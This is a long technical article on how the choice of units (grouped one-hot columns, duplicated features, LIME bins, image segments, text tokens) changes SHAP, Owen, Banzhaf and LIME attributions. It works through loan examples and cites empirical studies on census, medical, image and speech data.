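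One simulation measures the error using three numerical features and a category that is a, b or c with equal probability. The model is linear within each category, with coefficients of 1, 3 and 5 for a, −5, −10 and −8 for b, and 6, 1 and 0 for c. For one case in category a, switching between one-hot and dummy encoding changes the sign of the category's summed attribution, and the attributions of the numerical features also change considerably. Across 1,000 new cases, the errors relative to the true values were large in almost every case, and dummy encoding did much worse than one-hot encoding.

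The simulation is a hard test because the category reverses the effect of every numerical feature between a and b. Summing is harmless when a model has no such interactions. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves that the sum and the grouped value agree if the groups of columns are independent of each other and the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each group. A plain linear regression has this form, but a random forest usually doesn't.

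In a more ordinary case, Amoukou and colleagues trained a random forest with 86% test accuracy on the UCI Adult census data, using only marital status, type of employer, race and education. They explained 5,000 people's predictions both by adding up the credit for each feature's columns and by grouping the columns, and the two methods ranked the four features differently for 10% of them. An earlier version of the work, Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, shows one of these people, a married local-government employee who left school between first and fourth grade. Adding up the columns' credit makes education appear important for this person, while grouping the columns makes it appear unimportant.

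Ten percent is a modest rate, and Amoukou and colleagues expect it to vary with the data. The 2021 version used TreeSHAP's approximation of conditional expectations for both sets of attributions, and the later paper shows that this approximation is badly biased when features depend on each other. The 10% therefore measures how often the choice between summing and grouping changes the order with that approximation, not how often either order is correct.

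### Dividing a group's credit among its columns

Grouping the columns gives job a credit of 1/2 but doesn't split it between "permanent?" and "temporary?". Hardly anyone needs that split for a one-hot feature. It matters a good deal when income and debt are grouped, because an applicant may want to know which to change.

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, gives each group a total and divides it among the group's members. Like the Shapley value, it averages over orders, but only those in which the members of each group come one after another. For the lender, these are PTR, TPR, RPT and RTP. The record is last in two of the four orders and each job column is last in one, so the record gets 1/2 and the job columns get 1/4 each, which brings job's total back to 1/2.

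This agreement is an instance of the quotient game property. The quotient game is the game that remains when each group acts as one player. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give the property as

$$\sum_{i \in C} \text{Ow}_i(v) = \text{Sh}_C(v^{\mathcal P})$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the division into groups, $C$ is one of them, $v^{\mathcal P}$ is the quotient game, and Ow and Sh are the Owen and Shapley values. If the lender later splits job into five columns, job's total stays the same as long as the five columns are in one group and the model makes the same decisions for real people.

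The Owen value does not satisfy one of the Shapley value's properties, equal treatment of interchangeable players. It has to lack at least one, because Shapley proved that no other rule has them all. Under the lender's three-column rule, the columns are interchangeable because all three are equally necessary, yet the record gets 1/2 and each job column gets 1/4. Owen replaces the original condition with two weaker ones: interchangeable columns in the same group get equal credit, and interchangeable groups get equal totals. This is the right exchange if the explanation is about "job" and "credit record", but it looks arbitrary if the explanation is about the individual columns.

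The Banzhaf value is another candidate, and it needs no groups. It gives every possible set of other players the same weight, whereas the Shapley value first gives equal weight to each set size:

$$\text{Bz}_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) lists 2-efficiency among the defining properties of the Banzhaf value. This property means that if two players merge, the merged player gets exactly what the two got separately. It preserves the total credit of a split feature, but the credit of other features can still change. In the lender's original game, job and record each make a difference to one of the two possible sets of other players, so each gets 1/2. After job is split into two columns, each of the three columns makes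 a difference to one set out of four and gets 1/4. Job's total stays at 1/2, but the record's credit drops from 1/2 to 1/4, even though the record column is unchanged.

The attributions now add up to 3/4, while the output rises by 1, because Banzhaf values need not sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. A three-way split also fails to preserve job's total. If the model needs all three job columns and the record, each column gets 1/8 and job gets 3/8. Merging two of the job columns preserves their combined attribution but doubles that of the third, so the total is preserved when merging two columns but not necessarily when merging three.

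| Required job columns | Shapley, summed: job, record | Banzhaf, summed: job, record | Owen, summed: job, record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2 |

With ten required columns, job would get 10/11 of the credit under the Shapley value and about 1% under the Banzhaf value. Some categorical features in census tables have more than ten categories.

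### Copied columns

A table can also contain the same information twice, by accident or on purpose. Economists have studied deliberate duplication because it can be profitable. In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019) design a market in which firms sell features to buyers who want better predictions, and the sellers share the revenue according to Shapley values. The formula is the same one SHAP uses, but here it divides up a gain in accuracy measured over many predictions instead of a single prediction.

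In their example, two sellers offer identical features and each gets 1/2 of the revenue. The first seller then copies the feature and offers the copy as a new one. The revenue is now split equally among three identical features, so the first seller gets 2/3 and the second gets 1/3, although the predictions are no more accurate. With $K$ copies, the second seller's share is $1/(2+K)$, so nine copies would reduce it to 1/11.

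Han and colleagues work out what a single copy does in general. They assume that a copy adds nothing to a set of players that already includes the original. The combined credit of the original and its copy then exceeds the original's old credit by

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{(n+1)!}\,(n-2|S|-1)\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $n$ is the number of players before the copying. The factor $n-2|S|-1$ is positive for small sets and negative for large ones, so copying shifts weight towards what a feature contributes when few others are known. Han and colleagues prove that copying never lowers the total in games with diminishing returns, in which a player adds less the more players are already there. The data market is such a game: the feature is worth 1 if it comes first and 0 otherwise, and the formula gives a gain of 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3.

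The lender's model has the opposite structure, because a permanent job adds nothing until the record is known. By the formula, the credit falls by 1/6, from 1/2 to 1/3 (last row of the table of four rules). So duplicating a column can make a feature look more important or less important, depending on whether the other features can replace it or depend on it.

Under the Banzhaf value, adding one copy of a feature leaves the total credit for the feature and its copy unchanged. With $K$ copies, the total is $(K+1)/2^K$ times the original credit, which is 3/4 for two copies and about 1/100 for ten. Han and colleagues count this as robust because they want to remove the reward for cheating, and someone who loses money by adding copies has no reason to add them. In an explanation, however, a loss of credit is as misleading as a gain. Someone who includes ten versions of a credit score in a table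 is probably not trying to cheat, and a method that makes credit scores nearly disappear from the explanation has failed.

Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, trace the reward for copying to the conditional value function. A copy gets credit there even if the model ignores it, because knowing the copy reveals the original. They prove that the marginal version leaves every seller's reward unchanged, however many copies anyone adds. The argument has three steps:

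1. A copy is the original column plus random noise that is unrelated to the target and to the other columns.
2. A regression that is linear in its coefficients gives such a copy a weight of zero, since any weight on it would add noise to the predictions and no information.
3. The marginal version gives nothing to a column with zero weight, and the original columns keep what they had.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which holds on average. In a small sample, as Falconer and colleagues point out, the weights of strongly correlated columns vary a lot, so the shares do too. The step also requires the copy to be noisy. If the copy is exact, nothing in the data distinguishes it from the original, and a regression that penalises large coefficients divides the weight equally among identical columns. In a linear model, marginal attributions follow the weights, so the shares are again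 2/3 and 1/3. The proof does not cover random forests, which often use both of two near-identical columns because each split considers only some of the columns.

The marginal version does not protect against splitting either. The lender's 2/3 came from a marginal calculation, and neither job column was a copy that the model could leave unused.

### Are group explanations more stable?

Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at the US credit card company Discover Financial Services, describe another effect of near-copies from a lender's point of view. When many columns carry roughly the same information, each gets a small part of the credit, so a useful feature with duplicates can fall to the bottom of the ranking, below a weaker feature that has none. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the reasons, and a lender who takes them from the top of that ranking could leave out the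 main one.

If two models make nearly the same predictions, their conditional Shapley values are also nearly the same. Measured by root-mean-square difference over real cases, the explanations never differ by more than the predictions do. This matters because lenders retrain their models regularly, and applicants would be right to complain if the stated reasons changed while the decisions stayed the same.

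For marginal values there is no such limit. The models $x_1 + x_2$ and $2x_1$ already differed in this way when the two features were identical, and one of Miroshnikov and colleagues' examples extends the point to near-copies. Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two noisy measurements of the same quantity, $x_3$ is independent of both, and all averages are zero. A whole family of models fits the data almost equally well:

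$$f_\alpha = (1+\alpha)\,x_1 + (1-\alpha)\,x_2 + x_3, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The predictions of these models get closer to each other as the noise decreases. But the marginal attribution of $x_2$ is $(1-\alpha)x_2$ however little noise there is, so it goes from $x_2$ to 0 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The conditional attributions hardly change.

The pair's total hardly changes either. It is $(1+\alpha)x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2$, which is close to $2x_1$ for every $\alpha$ because the two measurements are nearly equal. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove more generally that if the groups are independent and each group acts as one player, the marginal and conditional versions give identical attributions, so the marginal ones are as stable as the conditional ones. The values within a group always come from the same person, and because the groups are independent, combining one person's group with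 another person's produces rows that could really occur.

Adding up attributions afterwards does not give the same guarantee. Take the model $x_2x_3$, where $x_1$ is a duplicate of $x_2$ that the model ignores, $x_3$ is independent of both, and all averages are zero. The marginal attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to half the output. Their conditional attributions add up to a third, because the duplicate makes it more likely that the value of $x_2$ is known before $x_3$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form one player, the marginal and conditional versions both give that player half. The Owen value also gives the pair a total of half in both versions, because it has the quotient game property.

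The theorem covers only group totals, so the division inside a group can still be unstable. In the family above, the marginal Owen value of $x_2$ also changes from $x_2$ to zero. Miroshnikov and colleagues can guarantee stability for a single feature if it is alone in its group or if the features in its group are independent of each other, but their groups are meant to collect features that depend on each other. The theorem also requires independence, or near-independence, between groups. Grouping the one-hot columns of education and those of occupation fixes the encoding problem, but people's occupations depend on their education, so these two groups do not meet this requirement.

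### Someone must choose the groups

Grouping columns greatly reduces computation. If one-hot encoding turns five features into 40 columns, an exact Shapley calculation requires evaluating about a trillion sets of columns, but only 32 sets of groups if each feature's columns are grouped together. The difficulty is deciding which columns belong in the same group.

It is usually obvious which one-hot columns to group, since the original table shows which feature each column came from. Even then, grouping cannot recover distinctions that someone removed before training, for instance by merging racial categories in census data. The original table doesn't show which features depend on each other, so grouping by dependence requires another method. Miroshnikov and colleagues use clustering to join columns with high mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one column reduces uncertainty about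 another. They tested it on seven simulated variables built as three independent groups, and it found all three. With ordinary correlation and the same cut-off, the method found six groups, because correlation misses curved relationships such as a sine wave. The groups also depend on the chosen cut-off, and if they change, the lender has to recompute all the attributions.

Dependence may also be the wrong basis for merging columns, given what the reader needs to know. Applicants' income may depend strongly on their postcode, but a letter that gives "income and postcode" as one reason would be of little use to an applicant, and even less to a regulator who wants to know about postcodes.

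Some features have no natural boundary. Suppose the lender's table has a column for contract type and another for weekly hours, and the model approves only people with a permanent contract, full-time hours and a clean record. The reference person has none of these. The record gets 1/3 of the credit if contract and hours are separate features, and 1/2 if they are grouped as "job". Either grouping is reasonable, so a lender who wanted credit records to look less important could keep contract and hours separate without changing the model or making an error in the calculation.

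## How does LIME's choice of units shape its explanations?

SHAP can use a table's columns as they are, but LIME builds its own units for every explanation. Most users accept the default units, so the defaults matter.

### From a number to a one or a zero

Suppose the lender's applicants are spread evenly in age from 20 to 60. LIME's default bins are then 20–30, 30–40, 40–50 and 50–60. When it explains the decision about a 33-year-old, ages between 30 and 40 count as 1 and all others as 0.

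Binning hides the difference between 31 and 39, and the ones and zeros then hide the difference between 22 and 58. If age is the only feature, LIME's coefficient is the model's average output in the applicant's own bin minus its average output in the other bins. Two very different models can therefore get the same explanation:

| The model approves | 20–30 | 30–40 | 40–50 | 50–60 | Coefficient for a 33-year-old |
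|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| anyone aged 40 or over | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2/3 |
| anyone under 30, or aged 50 or over | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2/3 |

Under the first model, the applicant would have to be older to get a loan, but under the second, they would also get one if they were four years younger. The four bins capture this difference, which disappears only when LIME merges three of them into "not 30 to 40". Sokol and Flach point out that this merging can make it pointless to choose bins that follow the model's decision boundary, because cells on opposite sides of the boundary become indistinguishable.

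LIME draws each variant's actual age from a bell curve that has the mean and spread of the training data in its bin and is cut off at the bin's edges. Two variants with identical ones and zeros can therefore be a 22-year-old and a 58-year-old. The first model refuses one and approves the other, and the difference becomes noise in LIME's linear fit. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, prove that such noise averages out as the number of variants grows (the default is 5,000), but the ages within a bin remain merged however many variants are used.

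Images and text avoid this problem because LIME can store the original pixels and words and restore them exactly. For tables, Sokol and Flach suggest drawing complete rows of real values first and then converting them to ones and zeros, since that conversion involves no chance. This approach requires designing a way to draw rows near the person whose prediction is being explained.

### What the coefficients depend on

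Sokol and Flach work out what a least-squares fit does with these ones and zeros. They leave out LIME's distance weights. For two features and a fit without an intercept, their result comes to

$$\theta_1 = \frac{\bar y_1 - r_1\,\bar y_2}{1 - r_1 r_2}, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{\bar y_2 - r_2\,\bar y_1}{1 - r_1 r_2}$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the coefficients. $\bar y_1$ is the model's average output over all rows that share the person's bin for the first feature, whatever their second feature. $r_1$ is the fraction of those rows that also share the person's bin for the second feature. $\bar y_2$ and $r_2$ are the same with the features swapped. The formula contains only averages and counts, so two quite different ways of binning can give the same explanation.

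Sokol and Flach's example has 24 evenly spaced points. One binning uses quantiles and puts four points in each of six cells. The other follows the model's decision boundary, so its cells differ in size, and Sokol and Flach add three points to each of two small cells.

| Points that share the person's bin for | Quantile bins | Bins that follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| both features | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
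| the first feature only | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| the second feature only | 8 | 10 |
| $r_1$ | 4/8 = 1/2 | 5/10 = 1/2 |
| $r_2$ | 4/12 = 1/3 | 5/15 = 1/3 |

Suppose the model approves everyone in the first row of the table, nobody in the second and half of the people in the third. Then, under both binnings, $\bar y_1$ is 1/2, $\bar y_2$ is 2/3, and the coefficients are 1/5 and 3/5. Without the six extra points, and with approvals in the same proportions, the second binning would give coefficients of 0.23 and 0.55. This small change comes entirely from the sample, since the model and the bins stay the same. Someone who controls the sample can change the coefficients more.

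LIME fits an intercept, so its coefficients also depend on the average output over all rows. Sokol and Flach write that rows sharing neither of the applicant's bins can affect only the intercept, but their own formula for this case shows that these rows affect the coefficients too. In the example, if the model approves all of these people instead of refusing them, the first coefficient changes sign, from 1/4 to −1/4, and the second falls from 2/3 to 0.

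LIME also generates its own variants and makes every bin equally likely, so an outsider cannot simply add extra rows. In the default version, the bins themselves are the place to look for problems.

### Moving a bin boundary

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a feature is the model's own coefficient multiplied by the difference between the average value in the person's bin and the mean of the other bins' averages. The invented score from earlier is age divided by 100, so the model's coefficient is 0.01. If applicants' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60, the four bins have averages of 25, 35, 45 and 55. For a 41-year-old, the difference is 45 minus the mean of 25, 35 and 55, or about 6.7 years, so LIME's coefficient is about 0.067.

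| Age | Shapley value | LIME, four bins | LIME, five bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | −0.01 | −0.067 | 0 |
| 41 | +0.01 | +0.067 | 0 |
| 49 | +0.09 | +0.067 | +0.10 |

With four bins, the 41-year-old and the 49-year-old get the same explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for any model, LIME gives the same coefficients, up to sampling noise, to everyone who falls into the same bin on every feature. If a model approves people aged 35 and over, a refused 33-year-old and an approved 37-year-old both get a coefficient of −1/6, so the approved applicant would be told that being between 30 and 40 counted against them.

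The 39-year-old and the 41-year-old are nearly the same age, but they fall on opposite sides of a bin boundary and their coefficients have opposite signs. With five bins, both fall into the middle one, from 36 to 44. Its average is 40, the same as the average of the other bins, so the coefficient is zero even though the model uses only age. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect with a linear model of ten features and training data spread evenly between −10 and 10. For the same model and the same case, going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

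A user who cares about exact values can ask for more bins. In a linear model, LIME's coefficients then approach the Shapley values in the table. But binning was meant to make explanations readable, and "aged between 41 and 42" is less readable than "in their forties".

Bins also determine how close a variant counts as being to the person whose result is being explained. For tables, LIME's default weights depend on how many of the variant's features fall outside the person's bins, not on how far outside they fall. Suppose a model outputs 1 for people aged 30 to 40 with incomes in the top quarter and 0 for everyone else. A 35-year-old with an income in the bottom quarter gets 0, and changing age alone would not change that. Yet by Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, age gets a coefficient of 0.23 for this person, compared with 0.32 for a 35-year-old in the top quarter. The variants that get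 1 have much higher incomes than this person, but they are in the same age range.

Garreau and von Luxburg consider this an undesirable artefact, which it is for a method meant to give local explanations. SHAP would also attribute some of the prediction to age (about 0.09 if age and income are independent), but it compares the applicant with the whole background and is not meant to describe the neighbourhood. They expect such alignments to matter less in tables with many features, where they are rarer. They also prove that, apart from sampling noise, a feature the model does not use gets a coefficient of zero, wherever the bin boundaries fall.

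### Letting a tree choose the bins

Quartiles depend only on how the data is distributed. Sokol and Flach propose choosing boundaries by the model's outputs instead, using a decision tree that repeatedly splits the data to make the outputs within each piece as uniform as possible. The tree would cut once, at 40, for the model that approves people from 40 upwards, and at 30 and 50 for the model that approves people under 30 or from 50 upwards. The 33-year-old's coefficient is now −1 for both models, but the explanations differ, because the first is about being under 40 and the second is about being between 30 and 50.

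Sokol and Flach recommend at most three bins per feature if a linear fit follows the binning, since LIME merges all the bins that don't contain the person anyway. They prefer trees fitted to the person's neighbourhood, because bins that suit one applicant may cut through the decision boundary near another.

They compared tree-based units with quartile bins on four datasets: wine types, breast cancer diagnoses, Boston house prices and the progression of diabetes. For each set of units, they measured how mixed the outcomes were within each piece. Classification used Gini impurity, which is zero when a piece contains only one class:

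$$L(H) = \sum_{c} p_H(c)\,\bigl(1 - p_H(c)\bigr)$$

where $p_H(c)$ is the fraction of points in piece $H$ that belong to class $c$. For house prices and diabetes they used the mean squared distance from the piece's average. In both cases they weighted pieces by the number of points in them. The trees reached about the same uniformity as LIME's ones and zeros with a fraction of the pieces, especially when each tree covered only a neighbourhood.

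The result favours trees, but the test was easy for them. Sokol and Flach scored the trees on the same data they had fitted them to, using a criterion very close to the one that trees optimise. They also used the recorded outcomes in place of a model's outputs. They argue that this doesn't affect the validity of the test, but it does mean that the test doesn't cover boundaries that a model has and the outcomes lack.

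The diabetes figures also show that a unit may be faithful to the data but describe too few patients to be a useful concept for a reader. Before the reduction to ones and zeros, quartile bins divided the 442 patients among 428 cells, so nearly every patient had their own cell, and a cell with one patient is perfectly uniform. To do better than these bins, a tree needed 224 leaves, or about two patients per leaf.

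Trees also change the kind of explanation the reader gets. A leaf such as "under 35 without a master's degree" is a single unit, and it doesn't divide the credit between age and education. Sokol and Flach regard this as an advantage, because a tree can represent interactions that a linear fit misses, and they suggest using the tree itself as the explanation. For a lender who must give a reason for each refusal, a path through a tree may well be better than a list of numbers, although it is no longer a feature attribution.

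### Image segments and the colour that hides them

LIME usually hides a segment of an image by filling it with the segment's average colour. Sokol and Flach tried this on a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 84% probability. They divided the photograph into 11 segments and hid all but one.

| How the ten segments were hidden | Probability of "Eskimo dog" | Drop from 84% |
|---|---|---|
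| each in its own average colour | 78% | 6 points |
| each in a different random colour | 56% | 28 points |
| all in black | 15% | 69 points |

If LIME's linear model fitted these outputs exactly, the coefficients of the ten segments would add up to 0.06, 0.28 or 0.69, depending on the colours painted over them. Painting each segment its average colour removes very little from this picture, because a patch of fur or snow looks much like its own average. Random colours remove more but leave the edges between segments visible, and those edges can outline a dog.

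Because a single photograph is weak evidence, Sokol and Flach ran a larger study with Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, and pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They cut each picture into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 segments and tried 11 ways of painting over them: six fixed colours, the average colour and four kinds of random colour. For every number of hidden segments, from none to all, they picked which segments to hide at random 100 times and measured the squared change in the probability of the class the classifier had originally ranked highest.

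Ten of the 11 methods gave almost the same curve. The exception was the average colour, which changed the probability least, and the gap widened as the number of segments rose. This is because smaller patches are more uniform, so painting them in their average colour only turns the picture into a mosaic. With one pixel per segment, each pixel is its own average, so hiding it changes nothing and every coefficient would be zero whatever the classifier does. The size of the units and the method of hiding them therefore have to suit each other.

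Sokol and Flach use these results to question the best-known example of LIME on images. Ribeiro and colleagues had trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. LIME's explanation of one of the classifier's mistakes highlighted the snow, and the example became a standard illustration of how explanations expose bad models. But a patch of snow filled with its average colour is off-white and still looks like snow, so LIME may hardly have tested what happens when the snow disappears.

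The doubt about the method is justified, but it gives little reason to doubt the conclusion. If hiding snow leaves something that resembles snow, LIME should underestimate the importance of snow, yet it highlighted the snow anyway. Ribeiro and colleagues had also chosen the pictures so that the classifier would learn to rely on snow. The problem is more worrying when an auditor suspects that a model relies on snow, sky or plain walls, runs LIME with its usual settings, and finds small coefficients for the background. The auditor could easily clear a model that does rely on the background.

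No single colour is safe for every picture. White did about as well as black on average, but it would suit a picture of a dog in the snow poorly, and blue may suggest sky or water to a classifier. Sokol and Flach also warn that their results may not hold for other classifiers and image collections. A segmentation algorithm that follows edges may not find objects. Sokol and Flach suggest letting people draw the units or merging separate patches of background into one, which would at least let an auditor remove all the snow at once.

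### Words, pieces of words and sentences

Removing words from text doesn't require choosing a fill colour, as hiding part of an image does, but someone still has to decide what counts as a unit. In an invented example, a model scores "not bad" as +1, "bad" as −1, and "not" or an empty text as 0. With words as units, an unweighted linear fit gives "not" a coefficient of 1 and "bad" a coefficient of 0. With the phrase as one unit, "not bad" gets a coefficient of 1. Most readers would describe the phrase the second way, although the word-level explanation shows how the model arrives at its score.

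Language models usually receive tokens, which can be words or parts of words, so an explainer that scores tokens has to combine those scores into scores for words or sentences before a reader sees them. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the SHAP values of a word's tokens, *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the largest token score, and *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores over sentences. Suppose "unaffordable" consists of three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and "debt" is one token with a score of 0.4. Adding the token scores ranks "unaffordable" above "debt" (0.5 against 0.4), but taking the largest ranks it below (0.3 against 0.4).

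None of these conversions is the same as hiding the whole word and observing the effect. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, measured how much this matters for recorded speech. They trained nine copies of a speech model that differed only in the random seed. The copies were at least 99% accurate on average and almost always agreed, so a reliable explainer should rate the same parts of a recording as important in each copy. For each of the 36 pairs of copies, they measured the overlap between the top 20% of scores.

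Scoring very short slices of sound and averaging the scores within each word gave an overlap that never exceeded 0.6 on spoken-command recognition tasks. LIME did especially badly on short slices, barely better than shuffled scores. Silencing whole words instead gave much higher agreement on the same tasks. A likely reason is that removing a hundredth of a second of sound hardly changes the output, so most of the scores are noise, and averaging them does not recover the effect of the word.

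Whole words helped only where the task depended on words. When the task was to identify the speaker or the speaker's gender, Shen and colleagues found no consistently reliable combination of method and input, presumably because clues to a person's voice run through the whole recording. Agreement between copies doesn't prove that an explanation is correct, but it does show that choosing the unit before the explainer runs can give a different result from merging smaller units later.

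Whether larger units work better can depend on the attribution method. *Tokengeist* (2026) compares sentences with words as units for tracing a statement in a long conversation back to the earlier passages it came from. The test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, with 20 conversations and 122 statements to trace. Sentences worked better for two attribution methods based on the model's attention, but words worked better for a third method, AttnTrace, which repeatedly tests random samples of the text. On one of the two sets of conversations, the proportion of true sources that AttnTrace's recursive version found was 0.28 higher with words than with sentences.

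*Tokengeist* still uses sentences by default, because AttnTrace needs more runs of the model as the number of units grows. Limiting computation is a common reason for choosing large units. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences. Keeping or removing each sentence gives between about 33,000 and 17 million combinations, and using single words would give far more.

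### Comparing video with words

Models that take both images and text raise a further problem, because their units are of different kinds. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, estimated Shapley values for models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Each unit was a video frame, a word, a number or a punctuation mark. They then compared the video, the question and the possible answers by the total size of the attributions in each part, ignoring signs, and by the average size per unit. The figures below are for VideoLLaMA3, one of the six models, on 50 questions from the EgoSchema question set.

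| | Video | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 180 frames | about 24 words | about 109 words |
| Share by total | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Share by average per unit | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Loss of accuracy when hidden | 26 points | 6 points | 48 points |

The video matters about twice as much as the question by total attribution, but the question matters almost three times as much as the video by average attribution. Both rows come from the same attributions, so the reversal is entirely due to how one counts the units.

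Pollard and Wray conclude from the low value of individual frames that the models make too little use of video. The last row of the table suggests more caution about this model. Hiding the whole video reduced its accuracy from 70% to 44%, while hiding the question reduced it only to 64%. These results fit the totals much better than the averages. A single frame may have a low value because the next frame shows almost the same scene. The totals are also imperfect because they ignore signs, so estimation errors in 180 small values add up instead of cancelling out.

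The choice of units also affects a newer score for how much a model answers from language habits without using the image. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) merges image patches into larger units but keeps each text token as its own unit, to balance the two kinds of input. It then averages the attributions separately for text and image. If the effects of the patches added up, merging twice as many patches into each unit would double the image's average, and the score could change even though the model and its answer had not.

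Users can also choose the units themselves. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets people divide a text into whatever segments they find meaningful before the explainer runs. Participants in the study rated the resulting explanations as more useful than those from two automatic methods. These ratings don't show that the explanations were more accurate, and users who draw their own segments can keep adjusting them until they get an explanation they prefer.

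Explaining a model that writes text also requires deciding whether the words it has already written count as features. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that has written "Le chien est" and is about to add "noir", the French for "black". If only the prompt counts, the credit goes mainly to the English word "black" in the prompt. If the model's own words count as well, "Le chien est" can also receive credit, because it helps determine the next word.

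## How far do attributions move in experiments?

The loan examples show that changing a feature's representation can move its attribution, but measuring how far it usually moves requires real data. Two studies tested this by binning people's ages. In 2025, Hwang and colleagues found that binning could shift age by up to 20 places in a ranking of importance. In 2026, Patel found that rankings hardly changed, although SHAP's attribution to age typically moved by up to 59 times as much as it does when SHAP is simply rerun. Both results can be right because the studies changed different things and measured the changes differently.

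### Training again on coarser data

Hwang and colleagues used two prediction tasks from US census surveys, using 2018 data from Virginia. ACS Income has 46,144 people and eight features, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. ACS Public Coverage has 25,524 people and 16 features, and the task is to predict whether someone on a low income has public health insurance. For both tasks, they one-hot encoded the categorical features and trained XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

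In their sensitivity tests, they binned age in the training data as well as in the data they explained, and trained a new model for each binning. As they added bins, the average attribution of age rose, and age was the most important feature for a larger share of people.

SHAP's smaller attributions may describe these models correctly, since a model whose only information about age is whether a person is above or below 50 can't use age much. But a reader comparing explanations from two lenders with different bins may wrongly take both numbers to be about age itself.

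Changes for individual people could be much larger than the average. With five or ten bins, of equal width or equal depth, age moved by up to 20 places in the ranking. Among people for whom age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. With equal-width bins, age's rank varied most for people in the third bin, and the shifts differed between people the model classified correctly and those it misclassified.

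Hwang and colleagues also changed the categories of race. They began with four (White, Black, Asian and other), then kept one separate, merged the rest and trained a new model. On ACS Income, the average attribution of race fell whichever category they kept separate. Keeping White separate lowered the average only slightly, but far fewer people had race as their most important feature. Keeping Asian separate greatly lowered both the average and the number of people with race as their most important feature, yet among those few people, the average attribution of race was higher than before the merge. This may be because only people for whom race had a strong effect still had it as their most important feature.

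The total for race is the sum of the attributions of its one-hot columns. Reducing the categories from four to two also reduces the columns from four to two, and the number of columns can by itself change such a sum, as with the lender's job columns. Some of the fall may therefore come from the summing and not from the lost information.

When Hwang and colleagues merged White and Black people into one category in the Public Coverage data, the attribution to race fell close to zero, although the model stayed the same. They suspect that being White is a strong signal for the model and that the merger dilutes it. About 98% of the explanations still pointed to the model's original decision, so an auditor who checked only the attribution totals would have seen little wrong. A deliberate choice of encoding can hide a model's reliance on a protected feature.

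For the person in ACS Income for whom age fell from first to fifth place, the attribution of age shrank from 0.99 to 0.37. In Public Coverage, the attribution of age for one 22-year-old became negligible after binning, because 22 is unusually young but falls in a band that is not unusual.

Shakhgeldyan, Kuksin and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in *Performance of the Models Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Patients*, a study of 4,674 people treated for heart attacks in Vladivostok, 318 of whom died in hospital. They built some models on measurements such as blood pressure and others on yes-or-no risk factors, such as whether blood pressure was below 95. Most of the models were about equally accurate, but the influence of the individual predictors differed.

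The cut-offs depended on the method used to choose them. For ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, different methods set the cut-off for danger at 31%, 45% or 51%. One method produced cut-offs so extreme that the resulting model was much less accurate than the others. Shakhgeldyan and colleagues also trained new models for the new representation and measured importance over all patients, so their results don't measure how much one patient's explanation would change.

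### Rerunning SHAP with nothing changed

Neither the census results nor the hospital results include a noise floor, so it is hard to know how much of the shift in a person's attributions would have happened without a change in representation. SHAP's output can vary between runs because it often tries only a sample of the possible groups of features, and because its background data is usually a sample of rows.

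In a 2026 study, Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP explanations change with the choice of background rows. They kept the model and the person fixed, drew five sets of 100 background rows, and compared the five resulting explanations in pairs. They did this on ACS Income, German Credit (988 loan applicants), Diabetes (392 patients) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers). All except German Credit had few enough features for SHAP to try every group of them, so the background rows were the main source of randomness in those three datasets.

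FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, had the least stable top three features of the five kinds of model tested. Its top three differed by more than a random baseline in 24% of pairs on ACS Income, 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. Replacing one of the three features is enough to exceed this baseline. On Give Me Some Credit, even the leading feature differed in 42.9% of pairs, compared with 4.4% on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes.

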